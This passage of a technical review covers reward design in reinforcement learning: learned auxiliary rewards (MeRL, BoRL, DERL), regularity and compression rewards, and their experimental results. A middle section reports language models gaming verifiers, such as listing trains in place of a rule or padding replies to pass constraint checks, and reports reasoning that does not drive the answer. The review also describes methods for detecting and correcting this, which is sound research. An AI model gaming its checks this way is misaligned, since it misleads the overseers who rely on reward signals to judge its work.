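The medal question mentions two columns, Nation and Silver. The silver program uses both, so its feature 8 is 1. The gold and rank programs use only Nation, so their feature 8 is 0.5. The entity features favour the tree program that mentions India. But the two programs about languages, "at least 20,000" and "more than 20,000", use the same number, column and count of expressions. All eleven features are equal for these two programs, so the auxiliary reward could not have favoured the correct one. The MeRL agent must have learned the distinction from other questions or chosen correctly by chance.

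The auxiliary reward is a weighted sum of the features behind a gate:

$$R_\phi(a, x) = \phi^\top f(a, x)\, R(a) = R(a) \sum_{i=1}^{11} \phi_i f_i(a, x).$$

Here $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$, $\phi_i$ is its weight, and $R(a)$ is the task reward of 0 or 1. The gate matters even with good features. For example, a program that returns the nation with the fewest silver medals uses the same columns as the correct program and is just as long, but it earns 0 because its answer is wrong.

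### Learning the weights from held-out questions

A policy that has learned to look up gold medals when a question mentions silver will fail on many other tables. Agarwal and colleagues therefore set some questions aside for validation and adjusted the auxiliary reward's weights so that a policy trained with that reward would succeed on those questions. Their method, MeRL, tunes the auxiliary reward for generalization, whereas an earlier two-level method tuned it to raise the task reward during training.

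Each round of MeRL has two updates. The policy, with parameters $\theta$, first takes one step of size $\eta$ on the auxiliary reward for a batch of training questions:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta \sum_{x \in \text{train}} \; \sum_{a \in \mathcal{B}(x)} R_\phi(a, x)\, \pi_\theta(a \mid x),$$

where $\mathcal{B}(x)$ is the buffer for question $x$. (The full objective also contains a term that keeps the policy's choices varied, which does not depend on $\phi$.) MeRL then computes how likely the updated policy is to write successful programs for a batch of validation questions,

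$$O_{\text{val}}(\theta') = \sum_{x \in \text{val}} \; \sum_{a \in \mathcal{B}(x)} R(a)\, \pi_{\theta'}(a \mid x),$$

and takes a step on $\phi$ in the direction that increases this quantity. The features play no part in $O_{\text{val}}$, which uses the task reward alone. The weights can affect it only by changing where the policy moved in the first update.

Because the auxiliary reward is linear in the weights, the first update splits into one part per feature:

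$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \sum_i \phi_i\, g_i, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta \sum_{x \in \text{train}} \; \sum_{a \in \mathcal{B}(x)} f_i(a, x)\, R(a)\, \pi_\theta(a \mid x).$$

The vector $g_i$ is the direction in which the policy would move if feature $i$ were its only reward. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial O_{\text{val}}}{\partial \phi_i} = \eta\; g_i \cdot \nabla_{\theta'} O_{\text{val}}(\theta').$$

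The right-hand side is the dot product of the direction in which feature $i$ pushes the policy and the direction that would increase validation success. The weight rises if these directions agree and falls if they oppose each other.

A policy with a single parameter $\theta$ illustrates this. It uses the column that the question names with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$, and otherwise uses the first medal column. At the start $\theta = 0$, so $p = 0.5$. On the medal question both choices succeed. Feature 8 is 1 for the named column and 0.5 for the first medal column, so its expected value is $p + 0.5(1 - p) = 0.5 + 0.5p$. The slope of this in $\theta$ is $0.5\,p(1-p) = 0.125$, which is $g_8$. A validation question then asks about silver medals on a table where different nations lead in gold and silver. Only the named column succeeds, so $O_{\text{val}} = p$, with a slope of 0.25. If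 $\phi_8$ starts at zero, its gradient is $\eta \times 0.125 \times 0.25 \approx 0.03\eta$. The weight rises, and the next policy update favours the named column more strongly. Feature 10 has the same value for both programs, so $g_{10} = 0$ and its weight does not change.

Validation questions have the same underspecified reward as training questions. If both programs succeed on a validation question, $O_{\text{val}}$ does not depend on $p$ and the question has no effect on the weights. If the buffer for a validation question contains only the accidental program, because the search has not found the purposeful one, then $O_{\text{val}} = 1 - p$ and the weight of feature 8 changes in the wrong direction. MeRL therefore relies on accidental successes being less consistent across questions than purposeful ones. A trick that works on most tables, such as taking the first row because tables are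 often sorted, would also succeed on most validation questions. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the method is still less vulnerable to accidental successes than training directly on the validation questions, because those questions influence the policy only through the feature weights.

### Choosing weights by trial runs

Agarwal and colleagues also tried a version that needs no gradient through the policy update, Bayesian Optimization Reward-Learning (BoRL). Each trial trains a policy with one set of weights for a fixed number of steps, then measures the policy's accuracy on the validation set. A statistical model of all the results so far predicts which untried weights are most likely to improve on the best score, and the next trial uses those.

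BoRL can optimise any measure of success, including ones that have no gradient, and it searches the whole range of weights instead of improving them step by step. It is also easier to implement, because libraries for this kind of search are widely available. Its disadvantage is that every set of weights needs its own training run. BoRL used 384 and 512 trials on the two datasets of table questions and 2,064 on the maze, about 20 times the number used to tune the other methods. MeRL adjusts its weights while the policy trains, so its auxiliary reward can change as the policy improves, whereas BoRL's stays fixed within a run.

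The two methods also apply the features differently. MeRL rewards each successful program according to its features, while BoRL uses the features to rank the programs in the buffer and trains only on the highest-ranked ones. A difference between their results could therefore come from how they find the weights or from how they use them.

### A fifth of the gap in the maze

The maze experiment used seven-by-seven grids with 14 deadly traps. Agarwal and colleagues reversed the order of the instructions to make them harder to interpret, so "Left Up Right" meant moving right, up and then left. They used 240 mazes for training, 60 for validation and 300 new ones for testing. Every agent received the correct trajectory for each training maze, and all but one also received a fixed number of spurious trajectories. The exception, called the "oracle", shows how well an agent could do without them.

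| Agent | Validation success (%) | Test success (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 73.0 | 69.8 | 3.2 |
| BoRL | 75.3 | 72.3 | 3.0 |
| MeRL | 83.0 | 74.5 | 8.5 |
| Oracle | 95.7 | 92.6 | 3.1 |

All four reached about 100% on the training mazes, so they differ in what they learned from them. On the test mazes, the gap between the task reward and the oracle was 22.8 points. MeRL closed 4.7 points of it (21%), although Agarwal and colleagues write that MeRL is able to "bridge the gap." BoRL closed 11%. Most of the harm from the spurious trajectories remained, even though the agent had a correct trajectory for every training maze.

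On the validation mazes, MeRL closed 44% of the gap. Its score fell by 8.5 points between validation and test, while the other three agents' scores fell by about 3. This suggests that its weights were partly fitted to the 60 validation mazes rather than to what makes a trajectory correct. However, the extra drop of about 5 points equals only three mazes out of 60. Each score is an average of five runs, with standard deviations of 1 to 4 points between runs, so the evidence for overfitting is not strong.

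The number of weights does not seem to be the cause. The maze has 272 features but only 18 numbers to learn, because the weights of the 256 pair features are computed from the 16 single-count weights and two extra numbers. BoRL also chose its weights by their score on those 60 mazes, over 2,064 trials, and its score did not fall by more than the others did. One likely explanation is that MeRL can change its weights throughout 5,000 passes over the data, each time to whatever pushes the current policy towards success on the validation mazes. This gives it far more freedom than a single fixed set of weights would.

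### Small gains on real tables

The two datasets of table questions are much larger. WikiTableQuestions has 18,496 questions about 2,108 Wikipedia tables, and at test time the agent sees new tables with unfamiliar column names. WikiSQL has 80,654 questions about 24,241 tables, and its questions need fewer kinds of operation. WikiSQL also comes with correct programs, which Agarwal and colleagues did not use. These are the test accuracies, averaged over five runs:

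| Method | WikiTableQuestions (%) | WikiSQL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAPO | 42.9 | 72.4 |
| MAPOX (better search) | 43.3 | 74.2 |
| MAPOX with BoRL | 43.8 | 74.2 |
| MAPOX with MeRL | 44.1 | 74.8 |

The full method improved on MAPO by 1.2 points on WikiTableQuestions, with 0.4 from better search and 0.8 from the learned reward. On WikiSQL it improved by 2.4 points, with 1.8 from search and 0.6 from the learned reward. The learned reward's gains are small but larger than the standard deviations between runs, which were 0.2 to 0.4 points. The larger gain from search on WikiSQL fits the finding that the mode-covering search helped most there, by filling the buffer with many more successes than MAPO had found.

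Overfitting does not appear in these experiments. On WikiTableQuestions, MeRL scored 0.9 points lower on validation than on test, similar to MAPO's gap of 0.7 points. On WikiSQL, MeRL's validation score was only 0.1 points above its test score. The eleven weights were constrained by thousands of validation questions, compared with 60 mazes in the maze experiment. The learned weights also agreed with intuition, favouring shorter programs and programs that use more of the question's entities.

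Test accuracy may understate the effect of the learned reward, because a program is scored as correct if its output matches the answer. Both programs for the densest tree in India therefore score 1, and accuracy stays the same when MeRL replaces an accidental success with a purposeful one on a test question. Agarwal and colleagues give three examples of such replacements but do not count them across the test set. Their results show that the policy generalizes slightly better, but not how many spurious programs it still writes.

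Re-ranking finished programs with the same eleven features did worse than MeRL, lowering accuracy on WikiTableQuestions by 3.0 points. Agarwal and colleagues trained the re-ranker to pick successful programs from the MAPOX policy's most probable outputs for the validation questions. The program that finds the nation with the fewest silver medals has the same features as the correct one, so such a re-ranker cannot distinguish them. Re-ranking is also limited to programs that the policy already generates.

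### Accidental success in language models

Developers now train many language models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program called a verifier checks the model's final answer and gives a reward if the check passes. The model's reasoning before the answer usually has no effect on the reward. *ContextRL* (2026) gives an example from a multiple-choice question about magnets. The model mistook two south poles facing each other for a pair that attracts but still chose the correct option, so a verifier that checks only the option would reward the response despite the mistake.

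Some models systematically reach the right answer for the wrong reason. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, told them which trains were eastbound, and asked for a general rule. A correct answer might be that a train is eastbound if it carries a red car. Some models instead listed the answers, writing that train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound and so on. A verifier that only tests whether the rule labels every listed train correctly accepts this list. In one case, GPT-5 disguised the list as a rule by writing that a train is eastbound if it has car 0_1 or one of several other named cars, which identifies individual trains by their cars.

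Helff and colleagues detected these answers by renaming the trains and cars and testing the same output again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed with the original names and failed with the new ones. Each model attempted 1,000 tasks in four tiers of difficulty.

| Model | Shortcuts out of 1,000 | Tasks solved with a real rule, hardest tier (%) |
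|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 44 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2 |

More than 90% of the shortcuts occurred in the harder half of the tasks, where real rules are harder to find. GPT-5 mini used more shortcuts when it had more computation for reasoning, but it also solved more tasks properly.

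Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts from the models they classed as trained without RLVR, such as GPT-4o and the Ministral models, and concluded that the behaviour is specific to RLVR. The comparison across models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and almost three quarters of the shortcuts came from GPT-5 nano. Two models known to be trained with RLVR, OLMo-3 7B and 32B, also produced none, while OLMo-3.1, which had the same training for longer, produced 13.

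Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on these tasks, identical except for the verifier. With the verifier that checked only the labels of the listed trains, the model's reward on the original tasks began to exceed its reward on the renamed tasks after about 250 steps. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. With the verifier that used renamed trains, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers one model and one family of puzzles, but it shows that training with a lenient verifier can be enough for a model to learn the shortcut.

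The renaming test and MeRL both rely on the fact that an accidental solution tends to fail when the circumstances change. MeRL checks for this failure using the whole policy's success on other questions. The renaming test checks a single output and corrects the task reward itself, so the designer needs no features or weights. It works because renaming the trains does not change which of them are eastbound. Table questions allow only a partial version of the test. A designer could shuffle the rows and run the program again, as long as the question is not about row order. This would expose a program that just returns the first row, but not one that looks up gold medals when the question is about silver.

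### Adding back what the verifier leaves out

Some tasks have no such transformation, so researchers add auxiliary rewards. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) studies requests with added constraints that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. The verifier checks only the constraint. With the five-number constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," to a request that it had answered well without the constraint. The reply passed the verifier, but judges gave it 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the unconstrained reply.

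Training on this verifier made the problem worse. Across five model configurations, the share of constraints the models satisfied rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while a language-model judge's average rating of how well they answered fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. To measure whether a response still addresses the request, Yoon and colleagues used the response's average log-likelihood per token under the model from before this training, given the request without the constraints. A bare list of numbers is an unlikely reply to a request for an explanation, so it scores low.

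The first version added a bonus that grew with this likelihood, but only for responses with a positive verifier reward. A small model learned to repeat itself, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91, below the 2.16 it received after training on the verifier alone. Requiring a positive verifier reward did not prevent this, because the repetitive responses satisfied constraints and so earned one.

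The second version, called CALIF, adds a fixed bonus of 0.1 if the likelihood falls within a range. The lower end is the likelihood of the old model's reply to the request with its constraints, and the upper end is the likelihood of its reply to the request alone. A response above the range loses both the bonus and its verifier reward. Across the five configurations, the models satisfied 34.6% of the constraints, with an average quality of 4.59. They lost more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction but kept the quality of their answers. Without the lower end, the small model's quality fell back to 2.16, and without the upper end it fell to 3.51.

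In mathematics and logic, the verifier leaves out the reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its final answer if it has to stop reasoning after $k$ tokens, and let $p_T$ be that probability after all $T$ tokens. Their measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is

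$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. A CIR near 0 means that the model would have given the same answer without its reasoning. A second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), compares two answers from another language model, one based on the reasoning alone and one based on the reasoning and the question. It is 1 if they match. To prevent copying, Yu and colleagues first delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning.

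When a 3-billion-parameter model was trained on 40 reasoning tasks with the task reward alone, CIR fell on 19 of the tasks and SR on 17. On tasks where both ended below 0.15, a model that answered directly, without reasoning, finished about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. A low CIR means that a person who reads the reasoning learns little about where the answer came from. The model may still have worked out the answer internally by a sound method.

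Adding either measure to the task reward with a weight of 1 raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. In principle, a model could game either measure. It could raise its SR by restating the question in its reasoning, which would give the other language model the same information in both cases. Yu and colleagues tested for this by also deleting paraphrases of the question, and SR still improved, which removed most of the concern. The formula for CIR favours reasoning that postpones the deciding step, because more of the shortened versions then lead to a different answer.

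*VeriLogic* (2026) uses formal proofs for a similar purpose. For each line of reasoning, the model earns separate rewards for reaching the right verdict, for a proof that a program can check, and for agreement between the reasoning, the proof and the final answer. A line of reasoning that reaches the right verdict but gives a proof that fails the check earns only the first reward. Steps written in ordinary language can still be wrong without affecting the reward.

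### Learned weights for language models

Yoon et al. and Yu et al. chose their weights by hand after trying several values. MeRL learns its weights instead, which is harder to do with a large model because differentiating through a policy update takes a lot of computation and memory. *Test-Time Meta-Adaptation with Self-Synthesis* (2026) computes this kind of gradient more memory-efficiently, but uses it to weight training examples instead of reward features. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise learns one weight for each synthetic trajectory.

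*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DERL, the closest successor to MeRL. DERL avoids MeRL's gradient by training a small language model, the proposer, to write reward formulas that combine features supplied by the designer. DERL then trains a policy with each formula and rewards the proposer according to that policy's success on validation tasks. Like BoRL, it needs a training run for every formula it tries. In mathematics, it tries eight formulas in each of eight rounds, which takes 64 trial runs before the final training run.

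The four features for mathematics were whether the answer is correct, whether it is in the required box, whether the text contains markers such as "Step 1", and whether the correct answer appears anywhere in the text. Cheng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition problems). With the task reward alone, it scored 82.6% on GSM8K and 58.8% on MATH. Averaging the four features with equal weights raised GSM8K to 86.5% but lowered MATH to 55.8%. The learned formula scored 87.0% and 60.2%. Rewarding format with equal weights therefore achieved nearly all of the learned formula's gain on GSM8K, and the learned formula's contribution was to avoid the loss on MATH.

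Learned formulas made a larger difference for agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The features were success and a rule-based score for the agent's steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. On types of task not seen in training, agents succeeded 29.7% of the time with the task reward, 30.5% with equal weights and 65.0% with a learned formula. The strongest competing method, which uses a hand-designed reward for the steps, reached 56.3%.

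Two further tests suggest that the proposer learns from its trials. On GSM8K, with a smaller policy and the same number of trial runs for each method, its best formula led to 79.2% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for formulas written by GPT-4o and 76.5% for random search. When Cheng and colleagues reversed the sign of the format feature, so that it penalised correct formatting, the proposer learned to give it a negative weight.

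DERL does not require a gate, so an agent may collect rewards for its steps without finishing the task. None of its mathematics features checks whether the reasoning is sound, so no choice of weights could favour a valid solution over an invalid one with the same format and answer.

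## Rewarding regular and compressible behaviour

MeRL's features compare a program with the question it should answer, and LEARN compares an agent's actions with an instruction. Many tasks have no such text, so the designer needs a feature computed from the behaviour alone, such as regularity. *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025) defines a sequence as regular if a simple model with a short description can generate it and if its past leaves little uncertainty about what comes next.

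The argument for rewarding regularity is that random behaviour is rarely orderly. Of the roughly 16.8 million possible twelve-move sequences in the maze, only 16 repeat one two-move pattern throughout. Random movement produces such a sequence about once in a million attempts, so a success that has this regularity is probably not an accident. However, orderly behaviour can serve the wrong purpose. The bicycle that rode in circles followed a very regular path. In the maze with the instruction "Right Up Up Right", a reward for repetition would favour "Right, Up, Right, Up", which reaches the goal by a route that the instruction doesn't describe.

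### Counting repeated relations between blocks

*Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play* (Sancaktar, Piater and Martius, 2023) introduces RaIR, a reward for orderly arrangements that is meant to help a robot arm learn about building by playing with blocks before it has any task. Designers often reward such play for novelty instead, meaning outcomes that the robot cannot yet predict. Sancaktar and colleagues observe that this favours throwing and flipping, where a tiny difference in the action leads to a very different result, over stacking and aligning.

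RaIR describes an arrangement as a list of symbols and counts how often each symbol occurs. If $p(x)$ is the share of the list that consists of symbol $x$, the reward is

$$r_{\text{RaIR}} = \sum_x p(x) \log p(x).$$

The reward is the negative of the list's entropy, so it is 0 if all the symbols are the same and falls as they become more varied.

In the direct version, each symbol describes one object, for example by its rounded position. In the relational version, each symbol describes the relative positions of two or more objects. Most experiments used pairs of blocks and recorded the distance between them along the table's length and width, $(|\Delta x|, |\Delta y|)$, ignoring height.

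Take four blocks in a row, each two block widths from the next. They form six pairs. Three pairs have the offset (2, 0), two have (4, 0) and one has (6, 0). With logarithms to base 2, the reward is

$$-\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\log_2 3 + \tfrac{1}{6}\log_2 6\right) \approx -1.46.$$

If the blocks are scattered so that all six offsets differ, the reward is $-\log_2 6 \approx -2.58$. If they form a tower, all six offsets are (0, 0) and the reward is 0, the maximum. The table compares this choice of symbols with two others. Only rewards in the same column are comparable.

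| Four blocks | Direct: each block's $x$ and $y$ | Pairs, ignoring height | Pairs, with height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | −3.00 | −2.58 | −2.58 |
| Diagonal row | −3.00 | −1.46 | −1.46 |
| Row parallel to the table's edge | −2.00 | −1.46 | −1.46 |
| Square | −2.00 | −1.58 | −1.58 |
| Two towers of two | −1.50 | −0.92 | −1.58 |
| Tower of four | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.46 |

The direct version gives a diagonal row the same reward as scattered blocks, because no two blocks share a coordinate. The relational version detects the equal spacing. It rewards towers more than rows only because it ignores height. With height included, a tower scores the same as a row, and a row is much easier to make. Sancaktar and colleagues found that the arm then made patterns on the table but no towers.

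Using the straight-line distance between blocks also rewards patterns rotated or mirrored at any angle, but in practice it mostly produced clumps. Adding colour to the symbols produced patterns that were regular in colour as well as position. Sancaktar and colleagues rounded to 5 cm, the width of a block, during free play. Finer rounding would require neater towers but makes them harder for the planner to find.

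They also tried replacing the entropy with the length of the symbol list after compressing it with bzip2, a common file compressor. This produced regular patterns too, but they preferred the entropy for two reasons. Programs like bzip2 work poorly on short inputs, and the positions of six blocks are only twelve numbers. Some numbers also compress better than others because of how a computer stores them. In a two-byte format, for example, 257 consists of two identical bytes and 258 does not, though a block at position 257 is no more orderly than one at 258.

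### Playing first, building later

In the main experiment, the robot played with six blocks for 600,000 steps. It trained five neural networks to predict the effects of its actions and used them to plan 20 steps ahead. The reward for play was

$$r_{\text{RaIR}} + 0.1\, r_{\text{dis}},$$

where $r_{\text{dis}}$ measures how much the five networks' predictions disagree. They disagree about events the robot has seldom seen, and less as it gains experience. Afterwards, Sancaktar and colleagues gave the robot reward functions for specific tasks, and it planned with the networks it already had. These are success rates in per cent, averaged over five runs. The last column shows what the same kind of planner achieved with a perfect simulator.

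| Task | Regularity and disagreement | Regularity only | Disagreement only | Perfect simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of three | 75 | 64 | 40 | 99 |
| Two towers of two | 77 | 62 | 52 | 97 |
| Pyramid of five | 49 | 25 | 14 | 82 |
| Pyramid of six | 18 | 10 | 2 | 81 |
| Pick and place | 90 | 74 | 90 | 99 |
| Throwing | 32 | 21 | 49 | 97 |
| Flipping | 63 | 65 | 73 | 100 |

The regularity reward greatly improved building and made throwing worse. The differences on flipping were about as large as the spread between runs. Towers and pyramids are the kind of structure that RaIR favours, and Sancaktar and colleagues had ignored height to favour towers, so part of the gain comes from the designers' knowledge of what the robot would later build. On a simulated four-legged robot, the method only marginally improved later success at holding poses.

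When rewarded only for regularity, the robot often lined up its blocks and then left them untouched for the rest of the episode. In the row of four, moving the block at one end onto the second block from the other end raises the reward from −1.46 to −1.25. But the reward falls as low as −2.25 during the move, so a planner with a short horizon may never find the better arrangement and leave the row as it is. Early in training, the robot stayed active because it tried to build patterns that its networks wrongly predicted would work. As the predictions improved, it moved the blocks less. The disagreement reward gives the robot a reason to break up a finished pattern, but when its weight was 1 instead of 0.1, the robot went back to flipping blocks.

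The robot receives the RaIR reward only during play, before it starts a task, so it cannot sacrifice the task to collect the reward. If it exploits the reward during play, it wastes practice. Because of this timing, RaIR also cannot make the robot prefer a purposeful success to an accidental one during the task.

### Action sequences that a compressor can shorten

Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, apply a preference for order alongside the task reward, and to the agent's actions instead of the arrangement of objects. They point out that walking and running repeat the same movements, and that a simulated walker's actions become more compressible as it learns. Their first method, SPAC, trains a neural network $\phi$ to predict the agent's next action from its previous ones. At each step the agent receives

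$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \alpha\big[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \phi(a_t \mid a_{t-\tau}, \dots, a_{t-1})\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the task reward, $\tau$ is the number of earlier actions that $\phi$ receives and $\alpha$ is a weight, usually 0.1.

Suppose the policy chooses "left" with probability 0.9 in the current state. If $\phi$ also gives "left" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is zero. If $\phi$ gives "left" a probability of 0.1, because the earlier actions made "right" more likely, the penalty is $0.1 \times \ln 9 \approx 0.22$. The average penalty is zero only if the agent's choices depend on its previous actions and on nothing else in the state. In effect, this penalises the agent for using information about its surroundings.

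The second method, LZ-SAC, uses the compression program LZ4 in place of the neural network. LZ4 replaces a repeated stretch of data with a pointer to the earlier copy. The penalty depends on how much longer the compressed action sequence becomes when the new action is added:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \alpha\big[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \mathrm{len}(a_{t-\tau}, \dots, a_t) - \mathrm{len}(a_{t-\tau}, \dots, a_{t-1})\big],$$

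where $\mathrm{len}$ is the length after compression. The term $\log \pi$ works in the other direction, because it rewards the agent for varying its actions. LZ4 needs no training, so its idea of order stays fixed while the policy changes.

What counts as regular depends on how actions are converted into symbols. Saanum and colleagues multiply each action by 100 and round down before compressing the sequence with LZ4. The actions 0.371 and 0.379 become the same symbol, whereas 0.379 and 0.381 become different ones, although they are closer together. The steady series 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 has no repeated values for LZ4 to exploit, but a neural network could learn to predict it. Saanum and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a powerful enough network could also learn to predict complicated sequences and would then no longer favour simple ones.

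The experiments compared LZ-SAC and SPAC with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards varied actions without regard to their order, on eight simulated movement tasks with five runs per task. LZ-SAC learned faster than SAC on most tasks, often ended with a higher return, and at worst matched it. SAC still did worse when its actions were made less random, so LZ-SAC's advantage seems to come from order across the action sequence. SPAC did best on two tasks, but on the running, walking and hopping tasks its return was only about 75% of LZ-SAC's because it had simplified its movements too far. On one task it held a joint's control signal constant for the whole episode, and its walker pushed itself along mostly with the left leg.

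Saanum and colleagues also divided each agent's return by the information in its actions. SPAC had the highest ratio on five tasks and LZ-SAC on the other three. They then added random noise to the observations, because an agent that relies less on its observations should lose less return when those observations are wrong. LZ-SAC kept the highest average return at every noise level, which they attribute partly to its preference for compressible actions. However, LZ-SAC fell to 28% of its noise-free return and SAC to 30%, which does not support that explanation well. LZ-SAC's lead under noise may simply reflect its better performance without noise.

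In a further test, each agent chose its first 15 actions normally, and the rest were drawn from the sequence model alone, without any observations. On running tasks, actions drawn according to how well LZ4 could compress them received nearly as much reward as those from the trained network. This supports the idea that good running is repetitive. However, these tasks reward speed throughout the episode, so the results provide little evidence about sparse rewards. Saanum and colleagues also did not test whether compressibility separates purposeful successes from accidental ones.

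*Reinforcement learning for inverse silhouette design and rapid laser cutting* (2026) shows more directly how a preference for regularity can reduce task performance. It used GRPO to train a model to design patterns of cuts that let a flat sheet open into a given outline. When half the reward was for matching the outline and half for regular cuts, the match was 94.8% and the irregularity score was 0.81. With the regularity reward and penalties for infeasible designs, but no reward for the match, irregularity fell to 0.60 and the match to 93.7%.

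### Inactivity as the most regular behaviour

An agent that repeats one action forever produces a perfectly compressible sequence. Schmidhuber (2007) makes the same point about observations in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*: a camera-equipped agent that always stays in the dark has an extremely compressible history and learns nothing from it. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this the "dark room problem". Sancaktar and colleagues' robot, sitting beside its finished row of blocks, is a mild case. A language-model agent rewarded for predicting its next observation has also settled into predictable states.

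In Saanum and colleagues' experiments, the task reward kept the agents moving, but it might not on a sparse task. Suppose an attempt takes 250 steps and the penalty for using observations averages 0.05 per step before multiplication by $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the total penalty is 1.25 without discounting, which exceeds a single success reward of 1. An agent that ignores its observations incurs no penalty, so it scores higher than one that uses them and always succeeds. Gating the penalty would not help, since a success would still total −0.25 and an inactive failure 0.

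An agent rewarded for regularity has little reason to stay inactive in an unstable environment, where it has to act to prevent disruption. *SMiRL* (2019) rewards an agent for keeping its observations familiar in such environments. It reports that combining this reward with a task reward can improve learning if catastrophic outcomes are also surprising.

Another approach changes the measure of order so that constant behaviour earns nothing. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes this for an agent that edits images, with a reward based on the mutual information between two patches $A$ and $B$:

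$$I(A; B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B).$$

Here $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about patch $A$ across many images, and $H(A \mid B)$ is the uncertainty that remains once patch $B$ is known. Both terms are zero if every image is blank, and both are large and cancel if the images are noise. The reward is positive only if the patches vary from image to image and resemble each other within an image. The paper cautions that an agent could still find a few structured images and cycle through them forever.

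### Rewarding improvement in compression

Schmidhuber's answer to the dark room is to reward the agent when its compressor improves. Let $C(p, h)$ be the number of bits that compressor $p$ needs to store the history $h$ of everything the agent has observed and done. When the agent learns, and its compressor changes from $p_t$ to $p_{t+1}$, it receives the number of bits saved:

$$r_{t+1} = C(p_t, h_{t+1}) - C(p_{t+1}, h_{t+1}).$$

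Both compressors have to process the same history. If the old compressor were scored on the old history and the new one on the longer history, the agent would lose reward whenever it observed something that took many bits to store.

Adding up these rewards shows which experiences pay. If an empty history takes no bits, the total after $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_{t+1} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[C(p_t, h_{t+1}) - C(p_t, h_t)\big] - C(p_T, h_T).$$

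The sum on the right adds up the bits needed to encode each observation as it arrived, and the last term is the number of bits needed to encode the whole history at the end. For example, a light sensor might take 1,000 readings, each either light or dark. In a dark room, the readings take almost no bits to encode, either on arrival or at the end, so the total reward is close to zero. Random readings take 1,000 bits both on arrival and at the end, so the total is again zero. If the light instead follows a rule that the compressor learns after 400 readings and can store in 50 bits, the readings take about 400 bits on arrival and 50 at the end, for a total reward of about 350. Once the compressor has learned the rule, the agent gets no more reward from the light and has to look for something else to learn.

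Rewarding compression progress removes the incentive to stay inactive, but it also removes the lasting preference for order. A steady walking rhythm stops earning reward once the compressor has learned it, so compression progress could not keep ranking a purposeful success above an accidental one. It rewards exploration, so it may help when task rewards are sparse. Schmidhuber (2008) reports in *Driven by Compression Progress* that such rewards helped agents collect task reward faster in his group's earlier experiments. He also says that his approach assumes curiosity is useful and ignores cases where it does harm.

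Compression progress is hard to use in practice because the agent has to predict what it is about to learn, which Sancaktar and colleagues describe as an open problem. Their disagreement reward has a similar effect, since it also fades as the robot learns. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes a research programme that combines a reward for learning progress with penalties for the computation the agent uses.

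Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show that an agent can maximise compression progress perfectly and still explore badly. They construct an environment with two buttons in which a policy can earn the highest possible total compression progress but miss evidence that another policy would have gathered. Their proof assumes that the compressor's description language is fixed before the set of possible environments is chosen. It is an open question whether the problem remains when the compressor has information about that set.

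A second example in the same paper concerns rewards for changes in an agent's beliefs. Four unknown bits make 16 possible worlds, all equally likely at first. One action reveals all four bits at once, and another reveals only three, one at a time. If the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the 16 probabilities, learning all four bits at once earns 15/16 + 15/16 = 1.875. Learning a single bit earns 1, because the probabilities of half the remaining worlds drop to zero and those of the other half double. The slower action therefore earns 3, so the agent prefers it and never learns the fourth bit. A reward for information gained avoids this, since it gives 4 for learning all four bits and 3 for learning three.

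## Robots that must walk well as well as arrive

Saanum and colleagues' simulated walker pushed itself along mostly with its left leg and still earned reward for its speed. A real robot that drags its feet, jams its joints against their stops or shakes its motors many times a second may break, or fall on ground that differs slightly from the simulator's. A reward for matching a commanded speed is underspecified because it can give such gaits the same score as a steady trot. Margolis and Agrawal note in *Walk These Ways* (2022) that nobody had shown that gaits learned from the task reward alone work on a real robot. Designers therefore add auxiliary terms, often more than a dozen.

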